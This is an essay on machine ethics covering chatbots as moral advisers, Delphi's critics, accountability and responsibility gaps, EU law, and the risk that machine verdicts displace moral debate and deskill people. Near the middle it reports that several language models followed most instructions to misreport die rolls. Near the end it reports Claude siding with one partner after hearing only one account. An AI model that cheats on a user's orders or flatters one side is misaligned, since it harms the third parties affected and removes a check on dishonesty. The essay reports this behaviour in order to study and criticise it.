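Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, point out that both sides' claims about inevitability depend on what people choose to do. If a driverless car leaves no time for a human to intervene, that is because somebody put the car on the road. The existence of landmines does not oblige governments to use them or invent better ones, and legislators could likewise require human control over machines. Sison and Redín also reject artificial moral agents because a machine following an algorithm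 can choose means but not its own goal. Such a machine could still handle a narrow task well, and Sison and Redín agree with Formosa and Ryan that its use should depend on the context.

### Whether a chatbot can abstain

The critics' proposal to restrict the context suits Corti and AlphaGo, but a general chatbot has no restricted context. A person needs moral judgement to advise a friend, so by Fossa's reasoning a chatbot takes on a moral role as soon as people use it as an adviser, whether or not its developer intended it.

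Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that a colleague has been claiming false expenses, and asks whether she should report him. The chatbot could refuse to answer moral questions. A refusal does not always take a side, just as a solicitor who says "that's for your conscience" has not approved of fraud. But the chatbot would have to recognise which questions are moral, and they are mixed up with the questions about work, money and relationships that people most often ask. It could hardly give personal advice if it refused all of them, and to refuse only some, its developer would have to decide which were serious or divisive enough.

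A machine could instead set out the considerations on both sides. This seems right for the question about expenses, since the woman knows the colleague and has to live with the result. But if a man asks whether he may beat his son for wetting the bed, a balanced survey of opinion would present cruelty as a respectable option. Staying neutral expresses a judgement that the question is open. An even-handed American chatbot in 1850, for example, would have treated slavery as an open question. Anthropic and OpenAI both reserve neutrality for contested matters, but deciding which matters deserve it is partly a moral decision.

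A chatbot also makes moral distinctions when nobody asks for a verdict. If the woman wants help with an email to her manager, it has to choose whether to call what her colleague did "theft", "fraud" or "irregularities", and it may suggest that she speak to the colleague first. If someone asked it to help falsify the expenses, it would have to either help or refuse.

A developer can therefore train a chatbot to avoid stating that particular people acted wrongly, which would remove many of the outputs that Delphi's critics object to. The chatbot would still make moral judgements about what to help with, which questions to treat as open and how to describe people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could still say that nobody should offer the public a machine with such a broad use. A bank's chatbot that answers only questions about accounts would satisfy them much better, though it would also need a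 policy for responding to a customer who asks how to hide money from his wife.

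## Who answers for a machine's moral verdict

If a bank's chatbot refuses to help a customer hide money from his wife, he can complain to the bank, which chose the policy and can defend it. It is harder to say who should respond when someone disputes a verdict that a model derived from thousands of strangers' opinions. Talat and colleagues think this makes machine moral judgements dangerous, because they can affect people's lives without anyone having to defend them.

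### Accountability, cause, blame and liability

Someone is accountable for a decision if others can demand that they explain, justify and answer for it. "Responsible" can mean this, but it can also mean that someone caused an outcome, deserves blame for it or is legally liable for it.

Suppose a babysitter asks a boy's parents about allergies, hears that he has none, and gives him a biscuit with nuts in it. He has a severe reaction. She caused it, but she is not to blame, since she took care and could not have known. The parents can still fairly ask what she gave him and why, and she owes them an honest reply. Whether anybody is legally liable for the cost of his treatment depends on local law as well as on how people behaved. In many countries, for example, even a careful manufacturer has to pay for the harm its defective product causes.

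The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum was already worried in the 1990s that computers were eroding accountability. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) reports, she contrasts accountability with liability. Once a court has found someone to pay, nobody else has to worry about liability, whereas accountability applies to everyone connected with an outcome. She also lists four things that help people avoid accountability: many people contribute to a system, everyone accepts that software has bugs, it is easy to blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of their software while disclaiming responsibility for how well it works.

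The notice on Delphi's website against using its outputs as advice partly resembles the last of these, but it is more excusable from researchers running a free demonstration than from a company selling a product.

### A verdict without an author

Talat and colleagues' argument about accountability runs roughly as follows:

1. People can hold only agents to account. A machine merely operates.
2. A model such as Delphi is not an agent.
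3. The crowdworkers are agents, but they did not make the new verdict, do not know about it and cannot change it.
4. The developers present the verdict as common moral sense, which no individual holds or answers for.
5. So the verdict has effects but no author.

The second premise is fairly safe, because even philosophers who think a machine could be a moral agent rarely claim that present systems are. The third is plainly true. A worker who wrote in 2019 that it is rude to run a blender at 5am did not know that a model would later use her sentence and many others to judge a stranger's conduct.

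The fourth premise concerns the developers. Delphi's makers wanted to keep their own moral opinions out of it, but this also lets them avoid defending its judgements. Talat and colleagues observe that Delphi is "conveniently not a voice of any particular person, organization, or company". They also object to the 2021 preprint's language about empowering Delphi to reason, pointing out that nobody says engineers have empowered a lift to ascend. When people describe a lift in the ordinary way, it is clear who is responsible for fixing it if it gets stuck.

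However, a verdict can lack an author and still have someone who must answer for it. Suppose a publisher compiles a phrasebook from travellers' suggestions, and one entry turns out to be a serious insult. The publisher did not write the entry, but it chose to print what strangers sent in, and tourists can reasonably ask why it did not check. Delphi's developers likewise chose the data, the training method and when to release it. Talat and colleagues can accept this, because they only sometimes suggest that nobody is accountable. They mostly say that the arrangement obscures who is accountable, which is much easier to defend.

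### One hospital bed

In an invented case, a hospital has one free intensive-care bed and two patients who need it. The hospital has bought a moral-prediction tool trained, like Delphi, on crowd judgements. A doctor types in a short description of each patient, and the tool ranks a 44-year-old mother of two above Victor, who is 58 and drinks heavily. Victor goes to an ordinary ward and survives, but with permanent lung damage. He asks why he did not get the bed.

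| Who | What they did | What Victor could ask them to justify |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | Labelled short sentences, a few of them about drinking or parenthood | Whether the labels were their honest opinions |
| Dataset authors | Chose the sentences, wrote the instructions and recruited the annotators | Why they gave so little context, and what uses they warned against |
| Model builder | Trained the tool, tested it and sold it to the hospital | Why opinions about everyday conduct should carry over to patients, and what mistakes turned up in testing |
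| Hospital | Bought the tool and made rules for its use | Why it used the tool for this purpose, and how patients can appeal |
| Doctor | Wrote the descriptions and followed the ranking | Why she mentioned his drinking, and whether she agreed with the result |

Most of the people involved could offer a reasonable defence. An annotator might say that she called it bad to get drunk in front of one's children but never said drinkers should wait longer for a hospital bed. The dataset's creators might have released it for research only. The builder might have told the hospital that the tool sometimes makes mistakes, and the doctor might have had only four minutes to decide.

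Victor, though, wants to know whether his drinking should have counted against him, and no one in the table decided that it should. There could be a medical reason, if heavy drinkers are less likely to benefit from intensive care, or the tool may have picked up the crowd's disapproval of drunks. Victor can't tell which from the ranking. If a hospital committee had written a rule about drinking, it would have had to choose between these reasons, and Victor could have challenged the one it gave.

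The hospital still has the most to answer for. It cannot explain the ranking, but it can be asked why it let a ranking that nobody understood decide who got the bed.

Harms in computing often have many contributors, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The causes included software errors, poor testing, a badly designed display and inadequate investigation of earlier accidents. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any one person, because each failure might have been harmless without the others. But that did not make everyone innocent, since several people could have acted differently and could be asked why they had not.

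### Matthias and the responsibility gap

Some philosophers make a stronger claim than Talat and colleagues. They think there is nobody we could fairly hold responsible for what certain machines do. Such a case is called a responsibility gap, after Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*.

Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With ordinary products, the instructions divide this control between the manufacturer and the user. If someone burns his house down while using a candle in the normal way, he is responsible, because he knew what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user expects that.

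Machines that learn make it harder to say who is responsible for what they do. Matthias describes a lift system that continually adjusts to the traffic in a tall building and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed since it was installed and has to make mistakes to learn. The building's managers could not have predicted it either. Matthias concludes that we must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that our usual ways of assigning responsibility will sometimes fail.

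Another of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in images of cells, in rural areas with no experienced pathologist. Its designers have made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but as a result it gives more false alarms. A healthy patient who gets a false alarm may suffer badly, but Matthias thinks the programmer did the best he could and is not to blame if users knew the program's limits.

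This seems right about blame but not about accountability. The programmer could not foresee which healthy person would get a false alarm, but he foresaw that some would, and he chose to make the errors fall on them instead of on people with cancer. He had a good reason for that moral decision and can explain it to anyone who asks. The lift manufacturer could similarly explain why it sold a system that had to learn by making mistakes in a building full of people.

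Matthias's argument also fits Delphi less well than it fits the lifts. Delphi does not keep learning from its users, so each version stays fixed and its makers can test it for as long as they like before release. They still cannot try every sentence a visitor might type, or work out the model's verdicts from its parameters. Nobody at the Allen Institute intended Delphi to excuse genocide for the sake of jobs, but anyone who trains a model on everyday situations and then lets the public ask it anything can expect some terrible answers.

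Matthias seems to have later come to see the gap as a matter of power as well as control. The Irish Times (2023) reports that he thinks closing it means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

### Sparrow's killer robots

The best-known version of the argument is about war. In Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007), an uncrewed aircraft controlled by an advanced AI system bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does so deliberately, perhaps to avoid the cost of guarding prisoners. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow considers who should face trial instead:

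- The programmers may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong targets. They also built it to learn and to depart from their expectations, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
- The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the machine out, as she would in firing artillery. But if the machine really selects its own targets, she did not control whom it attacked.
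- The machine cannot be punished in any meaningful way, because it cannot suffer.

He compares such robots to child soldiers, who can act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but understand too little to be responsible themselves. He concludes that using these weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can take responsibility for each death, partly out of respect for the enemy. He adds that relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were, which is also what Victor wants to know from the hospital.

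Sparrow's argument depends on machines that are far more independent than a moral-prediction tool. He accepts that an officer who fired the weapons in use when he wrote was responsible for them, as with other long-range weapons. By that standard, the hospital is responsible for its tool. But he also raises the case of a fighter pilot who has the final say over whether to fire but relies on a computer to tell her which aircraft are hostile. If the computer is wrong, it is unclear how far she is to blame. Victor's doctor relied on the tool in much the same way.

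Véliz thinks that the language of this debate encourages the confusion. She notes that Sparrow denies that weapons are morally responsible but still writes of their capacity to choose their targets, language that properly suits only moral agents. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* similarly objects that the argument for a responsibility gap presupposes something incoherent. Either a weapon really makes decisions and is responsible for them, or it does not and the people behind it are responsible. Sparrow would reply that child soldiers show there is a middle ground. But children become responsible gradually and already have feelings and purposes of their own, so they don't show that a machine could occupy the same position.

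### Assigning the duties beforehand

Other critics accept that responsibility can be hard to trace after a disaster, but think that people can prevent this by assigning duties beforehand. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that armies already have a suitable system in the chain of command, which distributes responsibility among people at different levels. Hospitals have a similar system, though a chain of command rarely extends to the company that supplied the software.

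The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several proposals that would include suppliers among those responsible. Donald Gotterbarn describes a programmer who wrote code to move an X-ray device up and down a pole. The code worked, but the programmer had not considered that someone might be underneath, and the device crushed a patient to death. Gotterbarn thinks programmers too often understand responsibility as a search for someone to blame, which encourages them to collect excuses. He wants them to see it as a duty to think about the people their work will affect. Kirsten Martin puts a similar duty on companies. In Martin's view, a firm that sells a risk-assessment program to courts has chosen to enter that setting and is therefore obliged to understand what matters in a judge's decision.

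Martin's principle works well for the tool in Victor's hospital, whose builder knew it was selling to a hospital. It works less well for a general chatbot, which people use in settings its developer never chose. But the developer does know from its own usage figures that people ask the chatbot for personal advice.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for what they call meaningful human control. The whole system, people included, must respond to the relevant people's reasons for using it. Each outcome must also be traceable to at least one person who understood enough to answer for it. That person need not have been in control at the last moment. A driver too drunk to steer still answers for the crash, because he chose to drink. The hospital probably fails the first condition. If it wants beds to go to those who will benefit most, a tool that reacts to disapproval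 of drinking is responding to the wrong reason. The hospital could meet the second condition by naming a senior doctor who has studied the tool's errors and can order it switched off.

None of these proposals proves that there will always be someone to blame. If everyone took proper care and an unforeseeable error still occurred, perhaps nobody deserves blame, as with the babysitter. But somebody can still be accountable, with the job of explaining what happened, changing the system and making sure the victim is compensated. Victor would lose more if nobody had that job than if nobody could be blamed.

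### Designers and the nearest human

Deborah Johnson holds that computers have only the purposes their designers gave them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she concluded from this in 2006 that we should assign responsibility by judging the designer, the artefact and the user together, because the designer's intentions influence what the user does. Like Véliz, she worries that calling the machine a moral agent would draw attention away from the people behind it.

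Delphi's makers intended to build a system that would return the answer its crowd would probably give, and to accept whatever followed from that in cases they had not looked at. They have to defend that intention, and Johnson's argument does not require that anyone intended Delphi's worst answers.

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies automation, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although she had little control over it. The operator shields the manufacturer and senior managers from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects passengers by absorbing the force of a collision. After an accident, the press and the public tend to look for human error by whoever was closest, such as a pilot or a maintenance worker.

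In Victor's case that is the doctor. The hospital could truthfully say that the tool only advised and she decided. But she may have had little time, no way to inspect the tool's reasoning, and good reason to expect trouble if she overruled it and the other patient died. People also find it hard to contradict a system they think is better informed. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship with an advanced automatic defence system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The crews of two nearby warships had identified the plane correctly, but did not challenge the Vincennes because they assumed it had better information.

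A person who approves a machine's moral verdicts can fairly be held accountable for them only if she has the time, information and authority to decide differently. A rule that a doctor must approve every ranking mainly protects the hospital if the doctor lacks these.

### Whether delegation makes people behave worse

People might also behave differently when they hand a decision to a machine, if they feel less responsible for what it does. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues' *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025) reports the largest set of experiments on this, 13 in four main studies.

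In the first study, 597 Americans played a game with ten die rolls. They earned one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two, and so on, so they could earn more by lying. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others told a simple program how to report for them, in one of three ways. Some wrote an explicit rule for each number. Some chose one of three sets of example reports to train the program on, which were honest, somewhat dishonest or all sixes. The rest set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate, and those who did behaved in much the same way.

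| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | About 95% |
| Through explicit rules | About 75% |
| By choosing training examples | About 50% |
| By setting a goal on a dial | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to cheat when they don't have to spell out the cheating. Someone who writes "if the roll is 2, report 6" knows that she is telling the program to lie. If she instead turns a dial towards profit, she leaves the details to the machine and can tell herself that she only asked it to do well.

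The last figure probably exaggerates the effect. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have been "honest" 14% of the time. Someone who left it near the accurate end counted as a partial cheat. The researchers also analysed the size of the false reports, which does not depend on this classification, and their main findings held. The objection applies less to the figure for explicit rules, because participants had to enter a false number to count as cheats.

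In a later experiment, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine. About a quarter asked for some cheating, and there was no good evidence that they asked machines to cheat more often. In a similar experiment about tax, where undeclared income reduced a payment to the Red Cross, participants asked for slightly more cheating from machines. On average, they wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income and humans to declare 85.0%. How vaguely people can give an instruction therefore seems to matter more than whether a machine or a person receives it.

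Human agents told to cheat as much as possible complied between about 25% and 40% of the time, even though they were paid to follow instructions. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of such instructions in the dice game, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. Compliance was lower in the tax task. The most effective remedy was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's message, while a general reminder about honesty was much less effective. All four models are old by the standards of 2026, so these rates may not apply to current ones. Still, the risk that a subordinate will refuse is a check on dishonest orders, and it disappears if the subordinate always obeys.

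The experiments measured cheating, not how responsible people felt. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about guilt and similar emotions but could draw no clear conclusion from the replies. The stakes were also tiny, at 60 cents or less in the dice game. A hospital manager who asks for a tool that ranks patients "fairly" may be in a similar position to the people with the dial, since she never has to say which factors should lower a patient's rank. But this is a guess, as nobody in the study made that kind of decision.

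Other research gives a mixed picture. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that acting through artificial agents can make people more cooperative in a game where everyone may lose money unless the group contributes enough. It also cites an experiment in which people who could delegate to other humans tended to pick those who would give away the least, so delegation can encourage selfishness even without a machine. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* looked at how people treat those who delegate. Participants were about as generous when someone had chosen to hand a decision to a language model as when the model had taken over at random, scoring 0.53 and 0.55 on an index of generosity. If people don't react badly to someone who delegates, social pressure may do little to discourage it.

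### What the law offers

Talat and colleagues mention that some legal systems let people challenge automated decisions, citing the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter for decisions based on health data.

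Victor's hospital would probably say that its decision was not "solely" automated, because a doctor approved it. The EU's Court of Justice weakened that defence in 2023, in a case about a German agency that calculates credit scores for banks. It ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to lend. The same might be true of a tool whose rankings doctors nearly always follow. In 2025 the court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how an automated decision used their data, and that handing over a complicated formula is not enough. An organisation could hardly meet this requirement by disclosing the parameters of a model like Delphi.

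Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that a person makes with the help of AI, so the doctor's involvement would not defeat Victor's claim. It applies when an organisation relies on certain high-risk systems for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected believes the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The high-risk systems include those for emergency patient triage, a category that may well cover a tool that ranks patients for intensive care.

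Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. But The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment to the Act had entered into force and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The new date for the kinds of system that Article 86 covers is 2 December 2027. It is less clear whether the amendment also postpones the right to an explanation. Since that right depends on a system counting as high-risk, Victor might not be able to rely on it until December 2027.

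Even with both articles in force, he would get only an explanation of how the hospital reached its decision and perhaps a human review. Neither article requires the hospital to show that its reasons were morally good. If the hospital admitted that the tool marks people down for drinking, he would have a specific reason to argue against, which he doesn't have now.

Neither Article 22 nor Article 86 of the AI Act covers private moral advice. A woman who asks a chatbot whether she may break a promise to a friend makes the decision herself, so Article 22, which governs automated decisions, does not apply. The AI Act's duties for users of AI systems exclude personal, non-professional use, so her friend cannot demand an explanation from her under Article 86. This is mostly sensible, because she is an adult and her friend can ask her directly.

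Anthropic found that Claude, after hearing only one partner's side of a quarrel, sometimes declares the other partner in the wrong. The user is accountable for what she does next, but she did not decide how readily the chatbot agrees with people. The developer did, at least partly, through its choices in training, and those choices affect many couples at once. Her partner would have good reason to ask the company about them, but he will probably never know the conversation took place.

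## How machine verdicts might cut moral debate short

Contestation means challenging a moral verdict and getting a response to the challenge. If Claude declares a man in the wrong after hearing only his partner's account, he cannot contest the verdict because he has never seen it. Talat and colleagues fear that a whole society could lose some of its capacity for contestation if people came to rely on machines for moral answers.

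Talat, Blix and colleagues gave this fear more prominence when they revised their critique. In the introduction to the first version, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), they conclude that moral judgements have no inherent usefulness if nobody can hold their source to account. In the 2022 introduction, they also call such judgements dangerous because they shut out debate and so undermine the social foundations of ethical decisions.

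### What dissent does

Talat and colleagues describe ethics as something people continually form and renegotiate by arguing and by dissenting from accepted norms. Their examples are slavery, which respectable institutions defended in the nineteenth century, and hostility to gay people, which was normal for most of the twentieth. In both cases, a minority once held the view that is now widely accepted, and had to disagree in public for a long time before prevailing. A machine that followed majority opinion in 1950 would have labelled a gay man's relationship wrong. Talat and colleagues call deriving moral norms from existing judgements "populism without democracy", because it appeals to the majority without letting people take a direct part in the decision or argue about it.

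The remark they quote from Mill, about universal beliefs that a later age finds absurd, comes from his *Principles of Political Economy*, where his example is the belief that wealth consists of money. He makes his case for dissent in *On Liberty* (1859), where he argues that a suppressed opinion may be true, or may contain a part of the truth that the accepted opinion lacks. Even if the suppressed opinion is entirely false, people who never hear their own view challenged forget the reasons for it and hold it as a "dead dogma". If Mill is right, a machine that gave everyone correct moral answers could still do harm.

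Argument alone did not defeat slavery or homophobia. Enslaved people in Haiti freed themselves by revolt, and slavery in the United States ended only after a civil war. Many people changed their minds about homosexuality when a friend or relative came out, without hearing any new argument. Debate can also make things worse, as when American defenders of slavery produced more elaborate justifications for it in the decades before the war. "Debate" therefore has to include protest, testimony and living openly in ways others condemn, and even then it corrects norms only sometimes. A machine's verdict would probably not stop a son from telling his parents he is gay, but it might affect what they say to him.

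### The displacement argument

The claim that machine verdicts displace debate has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People form and correct moral norms through open debate.
2. Debate requires reasons, challenges and replies.
3. Machine verdicts offer none of these.
4. People treat machine verdicts as settling the question.
5. So if enough people use machine verdicts, they displace the debate that corrects moral norms.

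The conclusion also requires that people would otherwise have debated the questions they take to machines. Someone who asks a chatbot whether it is wrong to give away a birthday present would probably not have discussed it with anyone.

The first premise could mean that debate is what makes a norm right. That would awkwardly imply that slavery was acceptable until the abolitionists won the argument, although they had said all along that it was wrong. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas avoids this by asking what everyone affected could accept in a free and equal discussion. Slavery fails that test however many slaveholders agree on it, because the enslaved could not accept it. But this ideal discussion never takes place, and a machine might conceivably help work out how it would end.

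Alternatively, there may be right answers that debate helps people find. Talat and colleagues seem to need a view like this, because they think a majority can be wrong. If there are such answers, a machine could in principle find them faster. But to check whether it had, people would have to debate its answers by examining the reasons for them and listening to objections.

Debate may also have value beyond reaching the right answer. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) lists six values that democratic institutions serve, only one of which is directly about making better decisions. The others include recognising people as equals, letting them exercise civic virtue, and giving them the chance to change their minds by dealing with opponents. If these values matter, people would lose something by handing their moral questions even to a machine that never made a mistake.

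The second premise is easy to accept, at least for debate in the ordinary sense. The third is true of Delphi, which gave no reasons and could not respond to objections, but it is false of current chatbots if it concerns a single conversation. A user can ask a chatbot why it said she should forgive her sister, object to its reason, and get a reply that addresses her objection.

But a user who wins an argument with a chatbot changes very little outside that conversation. The model's parameters stay the same, so the next person who asks is likely to get the answer she refuted. If she persuades her neighbour instead, he may go on to persuade others. The norm behind the chatbot's answers is much harder to contest than a single answer, because to change it she would have to convince the developer, who has no obligation to reply to her.

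A machine's moral verdict is hard to contest if it is hidden inside another product. Talat and colleagues imagine a moral prediction system built into an autonomous machine, whose users would have little room to object on principle. An online forum that used a model like Delphi to hide offensive posts would be a more familiar case. The author of a hidden post might never learn why the model hid it, and other members could not defend a post they had not seen.

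Delphi's history suggests that people often don't treat machine verdicts as final. Visitors tried to trick Delphi, journalists publicised its mistakes and researchers wrote papers criticising it, so it probably caused more moral debate than it prevented. It was a novelty, though, and people may be less critical of a tool they use every day.

Officials have also tried to close moral questions and failed. From 1836 to 1844 the US House of Representatives set aside petitions against slavery without discussing them, but people went on arguing in newspapers, churches and public meetings. Closing one forum does little to stop a debate if the others stay open. Chatbots could be different because people consult them in private, before raising a question in any forum. Experiments can show whether a machine's advice changes someone's opinion, but a person who changes her mind may then argue more than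 before. The fourth premise therefore needs evidence about what people do after they get the advice.

### Councils, families and a single adviser

Machine verdicts would displace debate most directly if they replaced decisions that people used to make together. Suppose a town council has to decide whether homeless people may camp in a park. It gives 3,000 written comments to a language model, asks which policy would be fairest, and adopts the answer without a hearing. Residents who lose a vote can see that the other side had more votes, which gives them some reason to accept the result. If they lose because of the model's answer, they cannot inspect how it weighed their comments, and it might have answered differently if run again. For these reasons Lazar and Manuali want language models kept well away from formal democratic decisions. They argue that a procedure for settling conflicts has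 to be fair, simple, secure, transparent and contestable, and that language models fail this standard.

The council might use the model only to summarise the comments. Lazar and Manuali are more open to this, but they cite evidence that such summaries capture common views and miss rare points that matter. If two wheelchair users wrote that the camp would block their only route through the park, the councillors might never hear of it. Officials who write summaries by hand also have biases, but the public can hold them to account, and the biases of different officials partly cancel out. One model's bias could affect every consultation in the country.

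To show that machine verdicts had harmed debate, researchers would have to find decisions that used to follow a hearing or a vote and now follow a model's recommendation, with fewer people speaking and fewer proposals changing in response to objections. Finding that councillors use chatbots would not be enough, since the councillors might be using them to prepare for a hearing.

Consulting a machine privately could also replace conversations between people. A few years ago, a woman thinking of moving her father into a care home against his wishes might have rung her brother, who would have objected and perhaps offered to have their father at weekends. Now she might discuss it with a chatbot for an hour and ring her brother only once she has decided. She may think about it more carefully than she would have with him, but neither of them has the chance to change the other's mind. Lazar and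 Manuali consider such conversations between people valuable in themselves, because each person comes to see the matter from the other's side.

Conversations like these can also produce new moral ideas. In 1975 a group of women in Ithaca, New York, compared their experiences of unwanted advances at work and adopted the name "sexual harassment" for them. Each had been dealing with what seemed a private problem. If each had instead asked a chatbot trained on the writing of the time, it might have given her tactful advice on handling her boss, and none of them would have learned how many other women had the same problem.

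People who take moral questions to chatbots may still discuss them with others, so chatbot use alone doesn't show that moral debate is being cut short. Zheng and colleagues found that religious people seek moral guidance from chatbots and from many other sources, which fits this possibility. However, people who like advice may simply seek more of every kind. Researchers could get better evidence by following the same people over several years, or by giving some of them access to a chatbot at random, and counting how often they discuss moral problems with friends and family.

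A different danger arises if one model advises millions of people. Families disagree about how much adults owe their ageing parents, and the usual answer differs between Manila and Manchester. If people in both cities asked the same chatbot and it always recommended "healthy boundaries", a norm that some cultures hold and others reject would spread without anyone having argued for it. Dissenters would also be harder to find, because fewer people would grow up with a different view. Churches and newspapers have had similar influence, but they usually had rivals who openly disputed their views.

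To prove that this was happening, researchers would have to find that users' opinions were moving towards the chatbot's answers faster than those of similar non-users, and that views outside the mainstream were disappearing among users. Agreement among the chatbot's answers would not be enough. Some convergence would be welcome, for example if more parents stopped beating their children, though Mill would still want those parents to understand why beating children is wrong.

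### Moral deskilling

People might also become worse at debate if they practise it less. In *Artificial Intelligence Decision Making and Moral Deskilling*, Green defines moral deskilling as the loss of skill at making moral decisions due to lack of experience and practice. The idea comes from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who adapted it from studies of what happened to machinists and other skilled workers when machines took over their tasks.

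Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, applies this argument to soldiers. Like Aristotle, she holds that people acquire virtues as they do skills, by practising them. Someone learns honesty by telling the truth many times, at first with an honest person's guidance, until she can judge whom to tell, when and how much. Soldiers learn restraint by making decisions about force and seeing the results. If software chose the targets, they would lose this practice, even if the software chose better than they did. Vallor thinks the loss would matter in itself, just as it would be sad if nobody could make beautiful things by hand any more, however good the factory versions were.

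She also argues that deskilling would undermine human supervision. A supervisor is fit to overrule a decision only if she has made many of the same kind and had the chance to learn from her mistakes. Once machines make all the decisions, new supervisors have no way to gain that experience. A hospital that requires a doctor to approve a machine's ranking of patients is therefore relying on a skill that the machine may gradually eliminate. Training on simulators might help, but Vallor doubts that a simulation has enough moral weight to teach virtue.

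A manager who has asked a chatbot how to handle every staff complaint for ten years might be at risk of deskilling. If an employee confesses in tears that he has been covering for a colleague who drinks at work, she has to respond at once. If deskilling has occurred, she will do worse than a comparable manager who has handled such complaints herself. Researchers could not mark the two managers against an agreed list of right answers, but they could record whether each noticed who might get hurt, asked for missing facts and could explain her decision.

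Vallor says that whether a technology causes deskilling is an empirical question, and she mentions fears in the 1920s that the telephone would damage people's capacity for moral interaction. Computers took over filing and copying, but many office workers moved to more demanding tasks. A manager who rehearses a difficult conversation with a chatbot may get more practice than one who avoids the conversation. Humanising Machine Intelligence's *TWCF Project Description* sets out a plan to study both possibilities with philosophy, social psychology and computer science.

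Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, accepts that technology can cause ethical deskilling but disagrees with Vallor about how. He thinks the most likely cause is a change in what institutions can do, not a failure of individuals to develop the right character. This would be a reason to examine the manager's company as well as the manager. If the company abolished its grievance committee because everyone had a chatbot, her staff would have nowhere to argue their case, however skilled she was.

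Vallor accepts some uses of AI in moral matters. She suggests restricting automation to tasks at which people are consistently and gravely inadequate. She also suggests having machines point out morally relevant facts to soldiers and give them feedback on their decisions. In *AI and the Automation of Wisdom*, Vallor (2017) goes further and says that the only acceptable use of AI is to support people's own moral and intellectual growth.

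### A machine that asks questions

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, share several of the critics' worries about machines that decide for people. They think such machines would leave no room for dissent or, therefore, for moral progress, and that people who merely obeyed them would lose confidence in their own judgement. They propose an assistant that would instead question the user, who would always give the first answer and have the final word.

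Suppose a landlord says he should evict a tenant because she is irresponsible with money. The assistant might point out that she has paid late only twice in six years, ask what he means by "irresponsible", and ask why he excused the same delay in another tenant. It could also explain how different moral theories would treat the case, warn him that he has slept badly, and help him carry out his decision. Lara and Deckers want it to do all this without favouring any values. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara (2021) likewise argues that AI could do more than human teaching to improve people morally only if it strengthened their ability to decide for themselves.

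An assistant of this kind largely avoids the deskilling objection, since the landlord has to do the reasoning. But it is less neutral than Lara and Deckers hope. They suggest it could warn users whose views differ greatly from common sense or the law, so that those users think more carefully. An abolitionist hiding a fugitive from slavery in Boston in 1850 would have received this warning, but the slave-catcher looking for him would not. They also want it to ask users for one ultimate criterion that makes all their moral judgements coherent. Someone who thinks promises and happiness both matter, and that no general rule ranks them, would keep failing this test, although many philosophers hold such a view.

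The tenant is also missing from the landlord's conversation with the assistant. An early teaching program that Lara and Deckers describe dealt with this problem better. It concerned Dax Cowart, an American who was severely burned in an accident and asked his doctors to stop treating him. Students could not reply to Cowart, but they heard his side from him in interviews, and they also watched interviews with his mother, his lawyer, his doctor and other medical staff. The program repeatedly asked them whether the doctors should do as he wished, and showed them other points of view that might change their minds.

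### An adviser that applies the user's own values

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) begin with a person who cares about the environment and wants to recycle an empty cup, but doesn't know what it is made of or where the rubbish from each bin goes. She may have the same trouble finding eggs from hens that really lived outdoors. The artificial adviser they propose would ask what she values, gather the facts and tell her which option fits her values best. If she had no worked-out moral theory, it could infer her principles from her answers to a series of cases.

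The advice is conditional. "You ought to go to this restaurant" is short for "if you care about animal suffering, you ought to go to this restaurant", so the advice leaves open what people should care about. The adviser would also give different people different answers, which reduces the danger of one model imposing one morality. It could correct some prejudices too, because a manager who believes in equality might learn that her choice of interviewees conflicts with that belief.

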